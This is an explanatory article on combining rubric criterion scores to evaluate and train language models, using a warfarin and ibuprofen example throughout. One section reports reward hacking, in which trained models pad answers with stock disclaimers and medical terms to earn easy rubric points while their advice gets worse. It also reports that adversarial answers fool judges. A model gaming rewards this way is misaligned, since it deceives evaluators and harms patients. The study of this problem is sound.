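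Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia propose learning the rule from the reviews. They assume only that each reviewer's private rule is monotonic, meaning that a paper with scores at least as high on every criterion never gets a lower recommendation. They then look for the single monotonic function *f* that comes closest to everyone's recommendations:

minimise Σᵢ Σₐ |*y*ᵢₐ − *f*(*x*ᵢₐ)|

Here *x*ᵢₐ is the list of criterion scores that reviewer *i* gives paper *a*, and *y*ᵢₐ is that reviewer's recommendation. The function *f* doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so it can reject every paper with unsound methods if the reviewers do. Once *f* is known, its output replaces each reviewer's stated recommendation, so every review's verdict is computed by the same rule.

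There are many other ways to measure closeness, such as squaring the differences. No correct recommendation exists to test them against, so the choice rests on three requirements:

- **Consensus:** if all reviewers give a paper the same recommendation, so does *f*.
- **Efficiency:** if one paper's recommendations, sorted from high to low, are at least as high as another's throughout, *f* doesn't rank it lower.
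- **Strategyproofness:** no reviewer can pull *f* closer to their own opinion by misreporting it.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, within a broad family of measures, only the sum of absolute differences meets all three, because it leads to the median. Suppose three reviewers agree on a paper's criterion scores but recommend 8, 7 and 3. The sum of absolute differences gives the paper the median, 7, while squared differences give it the mean, 6. If the third reviewer reported 1 instead of 3, the mean would fall to 5.3 but the median would stay at 7. The proof assumes that every reviewer reads every paper and that all agree on the criterion scores, which is rarely true of a grading panel.

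Noothigattu and colleagues applied the method to 9,197 reviews from IJCAI 2017, another AI conference. The shared function's scores differed from reviewers' recommendations by an average of 0.47 points, out of a possible 9. Its highest-ranked papers had a 79.2% overlap with the papers the conference accepted, so about a fifth of the accepted papers would have changed. They think the function's list is better because it reflects the whole community's priorities, but the overlap doesn't show which list is better.

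The size of the prediction errors can also measure how differently people combine the same criterion scores. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) applied this measure to evaluations of peer reviews and found an average error of 0.457 points on criterion scores not used for fitting.

### Learning how each judge combines the criteria

Noothigattu and colleagues decided against learning a separate function for each reviewer because most reviewers supply too few examples. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) addresses this shortage with a small neural network that shares most of what it learns across all judges and learns some adjustments for each one.

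The researchers collected conversations in which an AI system answers questions about Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. For each conversation, GPT-3.5 answered nine questions separately. Eight were about criteria such as naturalness, citations and conciseness, and the ninth was about the user's overall satisfaction on a scale of 1 to 4. The network received the probability that GPT-3.5 gave to every possible answer and learned to predict how each of 24 human annotators would answer, first on all nine questions and then on satisfaction alone.

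Training used 741 human ratings of 250 simulated conversations. For the test, 13 of the annotators held 223 real conversations with the systems and rated them. Errors in the table are root-mean-square errors in points.

| Basis for predicting the annotator's satisfaction | Error | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's own overall rating | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| That rating, adjusted to each annotator | 0.78 | 0.21 |
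| GPT-3.5's answers to all nine questions, adjusted to each annotator | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| As above, plus the annotator's own answers on the eight criteria | 0.29 | 0.72 |

Predicting the same average rating every time would give an error of 0.82, and GPT-3.5's own overall rating had a higher error than that until the network adjusted it. Most of the improvement came from adding the criteria. Without the annotator-specific adjustments, the error rose from 0.42 to 0.60.

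The last row shows that GPT-3.5's criterion verdicts limited the method more than the way the network combined them. Adding the annotator's own answers on the criteria to GPT-3.5's doubled the correlation, and using the annotator's answers without GPT-3.5's still gave a correlation of 0.625.

The error figures probably make the method look better than it is. On the simulated conversations, its error was 0.396 and its correlation was 0.401. If both figures cover the same ratings, an error that far below 0.82 would require a correlation of at least 0.87. The modest correlations are therefore the safer measure of how well the method ranks conversations.

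This kind of network predicts each judge's verdict, so an evaluator still has to decide whose predicted verdicts to use and how to combine them.

### What a fitted rule inherits

A rule fitted to people's overall verdicts reproduces how those people weighed the criteria, even if they weighed them badly. If ordinary users rate the warfarin answer for satisfaction and few of them know that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin, the fitted rule will give the warning almost no weight. A rule fitted to the AAAI reviewers' overall verdicts would have reproduced their priorities, not the ones the organisers were trying to introduce.

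Rare failures also make weights hard to learn. If every rated answer includes the warnings it needs, the verdicts contain no information about how much to penalize a missing one. Criteria whose scores rise and fall together cause a similar problem, because many different sets of weights then fit the verdicts equally well.

The rule also depends on the setting it was learned in. Hashemi and colleagues tested theirs only on real conversations about the same topics as the simulated ones. They warn that it could fail on new topics, or once developers build systems to score well on it. RAND's researchers had similar trouble when they fitted weights to 85 synthetic answers.

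Fitting weights is therefore a good way to predict a known group's verdicts. An organisation that wants to enforce its own standards has to decide for itself how to trade one criterion off against another, though it can use fitted weights to find where its graders depart from those decisions.

### Why equal weights don't give equal influence

A weight multiplies a score, so its effect depends on how much the score varies. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) study this for LLM judges that give each criterion a continuous score reflecting their confidence that the answer meets it. They define a criterion's *gain* as the judge's average score for answers that truly meet the criterion minus its average score for answers that don't.

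Suppose a judge can easily tell whether an answer is factually correct but is unsure what counts as an adequate warning.

| | Average score if met | Average score if not met | Gain | Effect on an equally weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factually correct | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Gives the needed warning | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Both criteria have a weight of one half, but being correct raises the total four times as much as giving the warning. A criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times its gain.

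To show how this affects rankings, Fan and colleagues split the difference between two answers' total scores into three parts. Let *K* be the number of criteria, Δₖ the gain of criterion *k*, and Δ̄ the average gain. *Y*ᵢₖ is 1 if answer *i* truly meets criterion *k* and 0 if not, *S*ᵢ is the number of criteria it meets, and εᵢₖ is how far the judge's score departs from its average for answers in the same position. Then *R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ = *B* + *G* + *E*, where:

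- *B* = Δ̄(*S*ᵢ − *S*ⱼ) ÷ *K* is the difference there would be if all gains were equal.
- *G* = Σₖ (Δₖ − Δ̄)(*Y*ᵢₖ − *Y*ⱼₖ) ÷ *K* is the effect of unequal gains.
- *E* = Σₖ (εᵢₖ − εⱼₖ) ÷ *K* is the effect of the judge's scatter.

Suppose answer 1 is correct and gives the warning, while answer 2 is correct but doesn't. The average gain is 0.5, so *B* is 0.25. Answer 1 is better only on the low-gain criterion, so *G* is (0.2 − 0.5) ÷ 2 = −0.15. If the judge gives its usual scores, *E* is zero and answer 1 leads by only 0.10. If the judge scores the facts at 0.75 for answer 1 and 1.0 for answer 2, *E* is −0.125 and the worse answer wins by 0.025. If answer 1's advantage had been in correctness, *G* would have been +0.15 and the same scatter wouldn't have changed the winner.

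The same pattern holds for real judges. When the judge was Mistral-7B, a small open model, the total scores put the better answer first in 99.0% of pairs where *G* was positive and 86.4% of those where it was negative.

### Equalising the gains, or clipping the scores

Fan and colleagues found that equalising how much each criterion adds to the score, on average, made rankings less accurate on PointRubric, a dataset with labels for each criterion. Using the true labels, which an evaluator wouldn't normally have, they rescaled each criterion so that answers that met it averaged 1 and those that didn't averaged 0. They measured the share of groups of answers in which every answer that met more criteria ranked above every answer that met fewer. The rescaling lowered this share from 75.30% to 70.26%.

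Rescaling removes *G* but enlarges *E*. In the example, raising the warning's gain from 0.2 to 1 stretches its scores fivefold. If the judge scores a good warning 0.1 below its usual 0.6, the rescaled score drops from 1 to 0.5. The same error on correctness lowers the rescaled score by only 0.125. Equalizing the gains therefore gives the most influence to scatter on the criterion where the judge's original scores differ least between good and bad outputs.

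This result may exaggerate the harm. The researchers estimated the gains separately for each small group of answers, so a gain could depend on a single answer and be tiny by chance. Estimates from more answers might do less harm.

Their own remedy, *Dual-Center Clipping*, limits extreme scores instead. It pools the scores for one group of answers across all criteria and splits them into a low cluster and a high cluster. It then raises any score below the low cluster's median to that median, and lowers any score above the high cluster's median to that median.

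For example, suppose answer 1 meets two of three criteria and scores 4, 4 and −4, while answer 2 meets only the last and scores −4, −4 and 15. Answer 2 has the higher total, 7 to 4, because of one very confident verdict, the 15. The cluster medians are −4 and 4, so clipping turns the 15 into a 4, and answer 1 then has the higher total, 4 to −4.

| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Gains equalised | Scores clipped |
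|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.30% | 70.26% | 77.22% |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.87% | 12.39% | 16.11% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.89% | 79.14% | 85.37% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 36.99% | 21.95% | 42.12% |

Clipping helped in all four tests, though only slightly in most. Nearly all of the benefit came from the upper limit. Clipping at both ends ranked 1,007 of 1,964 groups correctly, and clipping only high scores ranked 1,004 correctly. The effect was larger in training. A model trained on clipped scores reached 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 for one trained on raw scores and 43.3 before training.

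### How much the weights matter

Changing the judge mattered far more than clipping did. Replacing Mistral-7B with the larger Qwen3.6-27B raised the share of correctly ranked groups by almost 10 percentage points on PointRubric and by 22 on RubricHub-6.

Qian and colleagues isolated the effect of the weights by keeping the criteria and the criterion verdicts fixed. They compared weights based on 1-to-5 importance ratings with a scheme that adjusts the weights statistically, one that combines criteria in a hierarchy, and both together. They measured how often the total score picked the response that people preferred. With one judge, the rating-based weights alone were the most accurate, at 73.20%. With the other, the statistical adjustment raised accuracy from 73.00% to 73.27%, the largest gain in the study, and the hierarchy lowered it to 71.33%.

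These are all weighted averages, so the result doesn't show whether the decision rule matters. Requiring every criterion to pass could give very different verdicts. Choosing the better of two responses is also a weak test of the weights, because many sets of weights give the same winner when one response is better on most criteria. A fixed cut-off can be more sensitive to the weights. The warfarin answer, for example, passed with equal weights but failed when the warning carried half the total weight.

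Fan and colleagues also tested whether stated importance works as a weight. PointRubric gives hard requirements 3 points and soft ones 1, and the test defined the correct ranking as the one these points produce when applied to the true labels. Weighting the judge's scores by the same points was still no better than weighting them equally. It ranked more groups correctly in four of ten settings, fewer in four, and the same number in two. Weights learned from labelled rankings beat equal weights in nine of the ten, but most improvements were under 2 points. Stated importance would be the right weight if the judge's verdicts were perfect, but the judge's unequal gains across criteria distort it.

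### Weighting verdicts by what they reveal

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for scoring exams, treats each verdict as evidence about an underlying quality. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, apply it to training. Each criterion has a *difficulty b*, the quality at which an answer has an even chance of meeting it, and a *discrimination a*, which measures how sharply that chance rises with quality. An answer of quality *z* meets the criterion with probability:

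P(met) = Φ(*a*(*z* − *b*))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. A network, updated during training, predicts *a* and *b* from the wording of the prompt and the criterion. The reward is the value of *z* that best fits all of an answer's verdicts, given the prior assumption that most answers are near average.

This can separate answers that a sum treats as equal. Suppose three criteria have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, all with a discrimination of 1, and quality has a standard normal distribution. An answer that meets only the two easier criteria gets an estimated quality of 0.34. An answer that meets only the two harder ones gets 0.25, because failing the easy criterion counts against it more than passing the hard one counts in its favour.

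Yazdani and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, once with these rewards and once with an ordinary weighted sum. Averaged over four datasets, the model trained with item response theory met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than the one trained with the weighted sum. With two other models, the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points. Each condition had only one training run, so the advantage isn't yet well established. The method also identifies which criteria are most informative to check next. With half of the criteria judged, the trained model scored within 0.1 points of one trained on the weighted sum of all of them.

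Discrimination measures how much a criterion's verdict reveals about quality, not how much the criterion should count. If good and bad answers omit the ibuprofen warning about equally often, the warning has low discrimination and hardly affects the reward, however dangerous the omission is. The method also assumes that all criteria reflect one shared quality. But an answer can be easier to read because it leaves out a complicated warning, and a single quality can't represent that trade-off.

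### Rescaling scores within a group

In training, a criterion can also lose influence because all the answers get nearly the same score on it. For example, if a program scores transcriptions by their similarity to the correct text, one with a single mistake and one with ten can both score above 0.9. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, therefore spread out each criterion's scores within the group of answers to the same prompt, so that the differences count.

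Simple stretching changes the lowest score in a group to 0 and the highest to 1, which is dangerous when every answer fails. If three answers score 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the ibuprofen warning, the answer that scored 0.3 gets full credit for an inadequate warning.

Yu and colleagues prevent this with a threshold. If no answer in the group scores above it, the stretched scores run only from 0 to 0.5. If every answer reaches it, they run from 0.5 to 1. With a threshold of 0.5, the three weak warnings would get 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

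The threshold reduces the false credit but doesn't remove it. The method treats a criterion scored 0.5 as partly satisfied, and an answer can keep its reward with one partly satisfied essential criterion. An answer with the best of three inadequate warnings could therefore still earn a reward if it fully met its other essential criteria. An evaluator can prevent this by checking essential criteria on the original scores before stretching them.

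Stretched scores also aren't suitable for release decisions, because they depend on which other answers are in the group. The same warning could get 0.5 when grouped with two worse ones and 0 when grouped with two better ones.

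## Fatal failures and criteria that depend on each other

Suppose a chatbot tells the man on warfarin that ibuprofen is safe for him and cites a real trial in which ibuprofen eased back pain. The rubric gives 10 points for a correct central claim and 5 for using evidence. A careful judge marks the claim criterion "not met" and the evidence criterion "met", because the trial exists and the chatbot describes it accurately. A weighted sum gives the answer 5 of 15 points, or 0.33, even though the citation only makes dangerous advice more convincing.

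*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *false credit propagation* for this error, in which a criterion adds or subtracts points even though the condition that makes it relevant is absent. A better judge wouldn't prevent it, because both criterion verdicts are right. Lowering the weight on evidence would reduce the false credit, but it would also reduce the credit for answers that support a true claim, so the evaluator has to change the decision rule.

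### Vetoes, caps, prerequisites and activation conditions

| Addition to the rule | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Veto | One failure sets the whole score to zero | The answer says ibuprofen is safe with warfarin |
| Cap | One failure limits how high the total can go | The answer warns about ibuprofen, but too faintly |
| Prerequisite | A criterion earns credit only if another is met | Evidence counts only if the claim it supports is correct |
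| Activation condition | A criterion applies only in a certain context | A penalty for hiding uncertainty applies only if the answer gives medical advice |

A veto is appropriate for a failure that makes the output unusable whatever else it contains. As under an all-must-pass rule, one false alarm is enough to reject a good output, so an evaluator should use few vetoes and have a person confirm them where possible.

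A cap suits a serious failure when the evaluator still needs to tell bad outputs apart. Jiang and colleagues recommend caps for safety-critical omissions in medical rubrics but haven't tested them. They cite a study by Ismail and colleagues with five difficult clinical scenarios and 184 criteria. Models met 80% to 90% of the simple, low-stakes criteria but only 32.4% to 41.7% of the most critical ones, and no model met more than half of those critical criteria even once. If every critical criterion carried a veto, most answers would probably score zero.

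If a failure caps the score at 0.4, answers that would have scored 0.5 and 0.9 both get 0.4. Multiplying their scores by 0.4 instead gives 0.20 and 0.36, which keeps the better answer ahead.

A prerequisite removes only the credit that depends on the failed criterion. An evaluator can decide whether one criterion should be a prerequisite for another by asking whether meeting the second would still help the reader if the answer failed the first. A citation for a false claim wouldn't help the man, but advice to keep moving would still help him if the answer left out the dose of paracetamol.

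Activation conditions are for criteria whose relevance depends on the answer. For example, the judge can't tell from the question whether an answer will give medical advice or just send the man to a pharmacist, so the judge has to check the answer first.

### Ranking safety before quality

An evaluator can stop quality from offsetting a safety failure by comparing outputs on safety first and using quality only to choose between equally safe ones. This is called a *lexicographic* order because dictionaries sort words the same way, by the first letter and then by the next.

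To turn this order into one score, the evaluator can give safe answers the top half of the scale and unsafe answers the bottom half:

- A safe answer scores 0.5 + 0.5 × quality.
- An unsafe answer scores 0.5 × the share of safety criteria it meets.

A safe answer with a quality score of 0.1 then scores 0.55, while a very well-written answer that meets two of three safety criteria scores 0.33. Unsafe answers still get different scores from one another, which is useful in training.

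This order works only if safety has a few clear levels. If the judge scores safety from 0 to 100, almost no two answers will tie, so meaningless one-point differences will decide the ranking and quality will almost never count. A bare refusal also ranks above every helpful answer with a safety fault. Where refusing is dangerous, as with the bleeding haemophilia patient, the safety criteria therefore need to require that the answer tell the clinician to call for help.

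Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule in training. An answer gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two of them, or if it repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. Otherwise, its reward is the weighted sum. Across three sets of training data, models trained with their full method averaged 77.7 to 78.2 on 15 visual benchmarks, compared with 76.4 to 77.4 for models trained on checks of the final answer. The full method also changed how the judge checked each criterion, so these results don't show how much the rule for essential criteria contributed.

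### How GEAR discounts unsupported credit

These rules are simple when the judge is sure whether a condition holds. Lv and colleagues designed GEAR (Graphical Event Aggregation for Rubric rewards) for cases where the judge is unsure. It discounts a criterion according to how likely its condition is to hold:

1. Before training, an LLM reads the question and the rubric and draws an arrow from each criterion to any criterion that depends on it. It doesn't see the answers, so the same graph applies to all of them.
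2. Each arrow gets a *retention factor* λ, the share of its credit that the dependent criterion keeps if the condition fails. The factor is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for an activation condition.
3. A judge reads the answer and estimates the probability *p*ᵢ that criterion *i* holds.
4. Starting with the criteria that depend on nothing, GEAR calculates an adjusted probability *q*ᵢ for each criterion.
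5. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted probabilities, divided by the positive points available.

In Lv and colleagues' examples, recommending warm compresses depends weakly on identifying a likely muscle strain, while concluding that low potassium is an unlikely cause depends strongly on explaining that the patient's potassium level is normal.

The formula for the fourth step is:

*q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ × ∏ⱼ [*q*ⱼ + (1 − *q*ⱼ)λⱼᵢ]

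The product runs over the criteria *j* that *i* depends on, and a criterion that depends on nothing has *q*ᵢ = *p*ᵢ. The term in brackets is the average share of credit that *i* keeps. With probability *q*ⱼ the condition holds and *i* keeps all its credit, and otherwise it keeps the share λⱼᵢ.

Suppose a judge is less certain about the ibuprofen answer. It gives a 0.2 probability that the central claim is correct, which has a weight of 10, and a 0.9 probability that the answer uses evidence well, which has a weight of 5. Evidence depends strongly on correctness, so its adjusted probability is:

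0.9 × [0.2 + (0.8 × 0.2)] = 0.9 × 0.36 = 0.324

The reward is (10 × 0.2 + 5 × 0.324) ÷ 15 = 0.24. The table compares this with other ways of treating the same two probabilities.

| Treatment of evidence | Adjusted probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of correctness (flat sum) | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Weak prerequisite | 0.61 | 0.34 |
| Strong prerequisite | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| Activation condition | 0.18 | 0.19 |
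| Hard gate that opens at 0.5 | 0 | 0.13 |

A *hard gate* treats the condition as simply met or unmet. Since 0.2 is below 0.5, the evidence earns nothing.

GEAR discounts only the criteria that an arrow connects to a failed condition. Suppose the rubric also had a 5-point criterion for clear language, with no arrow, and the answer earned all 5 points. The answer's reward would rise from 0.24 to 0.43, almost half the available reward, even though its central claim is probably false. GEAR therefore doesn't replace a veto.

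GEAR also discounts penalties, which can be dangerous. In one of the examples that Lv and colleagues give the LLM, a penalty for recommending a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy has the activation condition "Mentions the patient is pregnant". Suppose the penalty is 10 points, and the judge is 90% sure that the answer recommends such a drug but only 10% sure that it mentions the pregnancy. A flat sum would subtract 9 points, but GEAR would subtract only 0.9, so an answer that overlooks the pregnancy would escape most of the penalty. The condition should be that the patient is pregnant, whether or not the answer mentions it.

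### Why hard gates did worse than no gates

Lv and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a flat sum, hard gates and GEAR. They kept everything else the same and ran each version three times. A larger LLM then graded the trained models on medical conversations, long-form writing and legal case analysis.

| Model and benchmark | Flat sum | Hard gates | GEAR |
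|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HealthBench | 56.7 | 54.6 | 62.9 |
| Qwen, WritingBench | 74.1 | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| Qwen, PLawBench | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Qwen, average | 66.4 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama, average | 66.6 | 64.1 | 73.9 |

Hard gates did worse than ignoring the dependencies. A likely reason is that a small error in scoring the condition can remove all the credit that depends on it. Suppose the central claim is correct, but the judge gives it a probability of 0.45. With a hard gate at 0.5, the evidence gets no credit and the reward is 0.30. At 0.55, the reward would be 0.67. The same change raises GEAR's reward only from 0.47 to 0.56.

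Two further results support this explanation. In 300 cases, people judged whether each condition actually held. When a condition held, hard gates kept 23% of the credit that depended on it, while GEAR kept 65%. When a condition didn't hold, the average false credit or penalty was 8.2% of the available points under a flat sum and 1.0% under GEAR.

Lv and colleagues also tested GEAR with much stronger discounts, lowering the retention factors to about 0.13, 0.002 and 0. These are close to a hard gate's, but this version still used the judge's probability for each condition instead of a yes or no. Its Qwen average was 68.0, compared with 64.0 for hard gates and 72.6 for normal GEAR. About half of the gap between hard gates and normal GEAR therefore seems to come from turning uncertain judgements into yes-or-no decisions.

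The arrows also need to be correct. Rewiring them at random lowered the Qwen average to 65.6, slightly below the flat sum. Two people checked 180 of the arrows and found 91.7% valid, but they didn't look for missing ones. A simpler option is to write the condition into the criterion, for example "cites evidence for a correct claim". With a flat sum, this raised the Qwen average from 66.4 to 69.9, a little over half of GEAR's gain.

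These results don't show that hard gates are wrong for a final safety decision. The scores are averages over many answers and don't measure how many dangerous answers would have passed. Coarse scores also do less harm in a release decision than in training. The experiment put a hard gate on every dependency, even the one between muscle strain and warm compresses, whereas a safety veto would normally cover only a few failures, chosen because nothing could make up for them. An evaluator can reasonably use soft discounts in training and still apply a veto before release, with a person checking the uncertain cases.

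### Rubrics shaped like trees

Long rubrics often group criteria under broader headings. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to test whether AI agents can replicate machine-learning research. Its rubrics for 20 papers divide each replication into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in a total of 8,316 criteria that a judge marks pass or fail. Each heading's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, and the score at the top is the overall verdict.

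A tree like this is still a weighted sum, even though it appears to put some criteria before others. A criterion's final weight is its share of its group multiplied by the share of every group above it. Suppose the warfarin rubric gives half the weight to safety, split equally between the ibuprofen warning and the dose, and half to quality, split equally among five criteria. The warning then has 25% of the total weight, so an answer that fails only the warning scores 0.75.

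Grouping lets the evaluator add criteria to one group without reducing the weight of another. If the evaluator expands the quality group from five criteria to ten, the warning keeps its 25% weight. In a flat list with equal weights, its weight would fall from 14% to 8%.

*PaperBench* defines its gates in separate rules. As a prerequisite, each submission must include a script that runs its code from start to finish. Without that script, it gets no credit for running the experiments or matching the paper's results, but it can still earn credit for its code. Using a forbidden source, such as the original researchers' code, triggers a veto. A program flags possible cases, and a person reviews them before the score is set to zero. Scores were set to zero in 10 of 646 runs.

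Starace and colleagues deliberately give credit for code so that the score shows partial progress, but that credit is weak evidence of a successful replication. For OpenAI's o1 model, scores on a version of the benchmark that grades only the code correlated at 0.48 with scores on the full benchmark. An evaluator who needs to know whether a result was replicated should require the matching result and report the partial credit separately.

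### How a model learns to collect easy points

Training can teach a model to earn whichever points are easiest. In an equally weighted sum, recognising an emergency earns the same reward as reminding the patient to drink water. The reminder is much easier, so training can raise the reward faster by adding reminders than by improving the model's medical judgement. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that adds a stock disclaimer to earn a safety point without assessing the danger.

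*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured this incentive before any training, by editing a model's answers to 300 medical cases. Naming one more relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as changing only the wording shifted it. A model could therefore get a higher reward by replacing its most important advice with a few medical terms.

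The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B and measured the *coverage* and *appropriateness* of its answers. Coverage is the HealthBench score under criteria written for each case, the kind of score that training was meant to raise. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and the training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear or buried in text. An LLM judged both.

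| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter answers | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-must-pass groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one stated score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Training on the sum of the criterion scores raised coverage by 5.5 points and cut appropriateness by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shortening the answers or changing the weights helped little, but grouping the same criteria, with their wording unchanged, recovered about a third of the loss. Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed a similar reversal to what rubrics leave out. This experiment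 shows that how criteria are combined also contributes, though missing criteria could still explain much of the rest.

Grouping helps because improving on an easy criterion adds little reward while the model usually fails a harder one in the same group. Suppose ten criteria have equal weight and three of them form a group. The model gives the ibuprofen warning 20% of the time, and it gets the dose and the daily limit of paracetamol right 90% of the time each. If the scores are summed, making any of the three 10 percentage points more likely adds 0.010 to the expected reward. If the group earns credit only when all three are met, and the three are independent, the same improvement adds 0.024 for the warning and 0.005 for the dose.

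But groups can be too large. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers to a single prompt had the same reward for every answer, which left the model nothing to learn from in those sets. Giving partial credit within groups worked about as well as all-or-nothing credit, with an appropriateness score of 36.3, so the benefit of grouping doesn't seem to come from strictness.

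The failure clauses in the last row of the table act as vetoes within a group. Each describes a fault, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. Removing them lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5, a small drop given how much the training runs varied. The group scores are still added together, so the model can make up for failing one group by meeting another. This may be why even the best of the trained models stayed well below the untrained one on appropriateness.

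The effect also depends on the task. Training on a sum of criterion scores lowered appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered little of the loss.

Grouping beat the flat sum here, while hard gates lost to the flat sum in Lv and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that the judge here gave a single verdict on each group, so errors on separate criteria had less chance to build up. The two experiments also measured success differently. Lv and colleagues' HealthBench result is a rubric score, like coverage, which rose here while the answers got worse. People who compared 250 pairs of answers without knowing which method produced them did prefer GEAR's to the flat sum's in 72.9% of the pairs that weren't ties. But they judged how well the answers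 fitted the rubric, and they didn't compare either model with the untrained one.

Other researchers add vetoes for the tricks a model learns in training. *CARE* (2026) adds criteria against such tricks and multiplies the ordinary reward by the verdict on each, so a single violation reduces the reward to zero. It also cites earlier methods in which similar vetoes worked well. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to describe images faithfully, cancels the credit for both the final answer and the positive criteria when the judge confirms a listed error.

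A veto stops a trick from earning reward only if the rubric lists the trick and the judge detects it. Yu and colleagues' judge was correct on 95% of criteria for ordinary answers, but when they wrote answers designed to fool it, it wrongly gave credit in 18% of cases. If a judge misses a violation that often, the trick still earns its full reward almost one time in five, and the model can keep learning to use it.

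## Testing an aggregation rule and reporting its result

Changing a weight or adding a veto changes some verdicts, and an evaluator who has to defend those verdicts needs to know which ones depend on such choices. Liu and Xia write that it is unclear whether the doctrinal paradox is a significant concern in practice. For a particular rubric and panel, an evaluator can find out with an audit:

1. Keep every judge's verdict on every criterion. In a separate request, ask each judge for an overall verdict too.
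2. Have experts give overall verdicts on a random sample of outputs, without seeing the rubric or the judges' verdicts.
3. Compute the overall verdict under the premise-based and conclusion-based procedures, using two or three plausible decision rules.
4. For each rule, calculate the conflict rate, the share of outputs on which the two procedures give different overall verdicts.
5. Send the conflicting outputs to a person, who reads them and decides.

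The experts should also see outputs on which the two procedures agree, because both can reach the same wrong verdict. If 5% of outputs have a fault that the rubric misses, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one such output.

### Six answers, three judges and four criteria

Suppose six patients who take warfarin ask a chatbot about back pain. Three judges grade each answer on whether it gets the facts right, warns about ibuprofen, gives the right dose of paracetamol, and suits the reader. The evaluator told the judges that an answer must meet all four criteria to pass. A doctor gives the expert verdicts. The judges give 72 criterion verdicts in total, so the table lists only the criteria that each judge marked "not met".

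| Answer | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C | Stated verdicts (A, B, C) | Doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none | none | pass, pass, pass | pass |
| 2 | facts | dose | none | fail, fail, pass | pass |
| 3 | none | none | none | pass, fail, pass | fail |
| 4 | warning | warning | none | pass, pass, pass | fail |
| 5 | reader | reader | reader | fail, fail, fail | pass |
| 6 | facts | warning | facts, warning | fail, fail, fail | fail |

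The evaluator tries three rules: an answer must meet all four criteria, any three, or at least three including the warning. The next table shows the verdicts, all computed using majority voting.

| Answer | All four, premise-based | All four, conclusion-based | Any three, premise-based | Any three, conclusion-based | Three including the warning, either procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
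| 2 | pass | **fail** | pass | pass | pass |
| 3 | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | fail | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| 5 | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 6 | fail | fail | fail | **pass** | fail |

The conflict rate is one in six when an answer must meet all four criteria, one in six when it must meet any three, and zero when the warning is required. The two conflicts involve different answers and go in opposite directions, so a conflict rate means little unless the evaluator also states the rule. Six answers are also far too few to estimate the rate, since one conflict in six is compatible with a long-run rate anywhere from 3% to 56%.

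### Tracing each change to its cause

| Cause | Sign | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling | Under one rule, the two procedures give different computed verdicts | Answers 2 and 6 |
| Incomplete rubric | The expert disagrees with the computed verdict and gives a reason that no criterion covers | Answer 3 |
| Judge ignores its own criterion verdicts | The judge's stated verdict differs from the rule applied to that judge's own verdicts, for a reason the rule excludes | Answer 4 |
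| Choice of rule | The two procedures agree under each rule, but the verdict changes between rules | Answers 4 and 5 |

In answer 2, Judge A objects to the facts and Judge B to the dose, and neither objection has a majority. A person can settle this by looking up the disputed fact and the dose. In answer 6, Judges A and B each find a different fault, and one fault isn't enough to fail the answer under the any-three rule. Judge C finds both faults, so each has a majority.

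Answer 3 passes under every rule and both procedures, but the doctor fails it because the patient's pain began after a fall. The evaluator could not have found this problem from the conflict rate. The evaluator should add a criterion about injuries and regrade the whole batch, since other answers may have the same fault.

Judge B also failed answer 3 after marking every criterion "met", while Judges A and B passed answer 4 after marking the warning "not met". The evaluator has to ask the judges for their reasons to tell these cases apart. If Judge B mentions the fall, the rubric is incomplete. If Judges A and B say that answer 4 is excellent apart from the warning, they are departing from the rule, and the evaluator should use the computed verdict. Schematic adherence measures how common such departures are but doesn't identify the outputs where they occur.

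All three judges agree that answer 5's language is too difficult, so more grading wouldn't settle its verdict. The organisation has to decide whether difficult language should fail an otherwise good answer.

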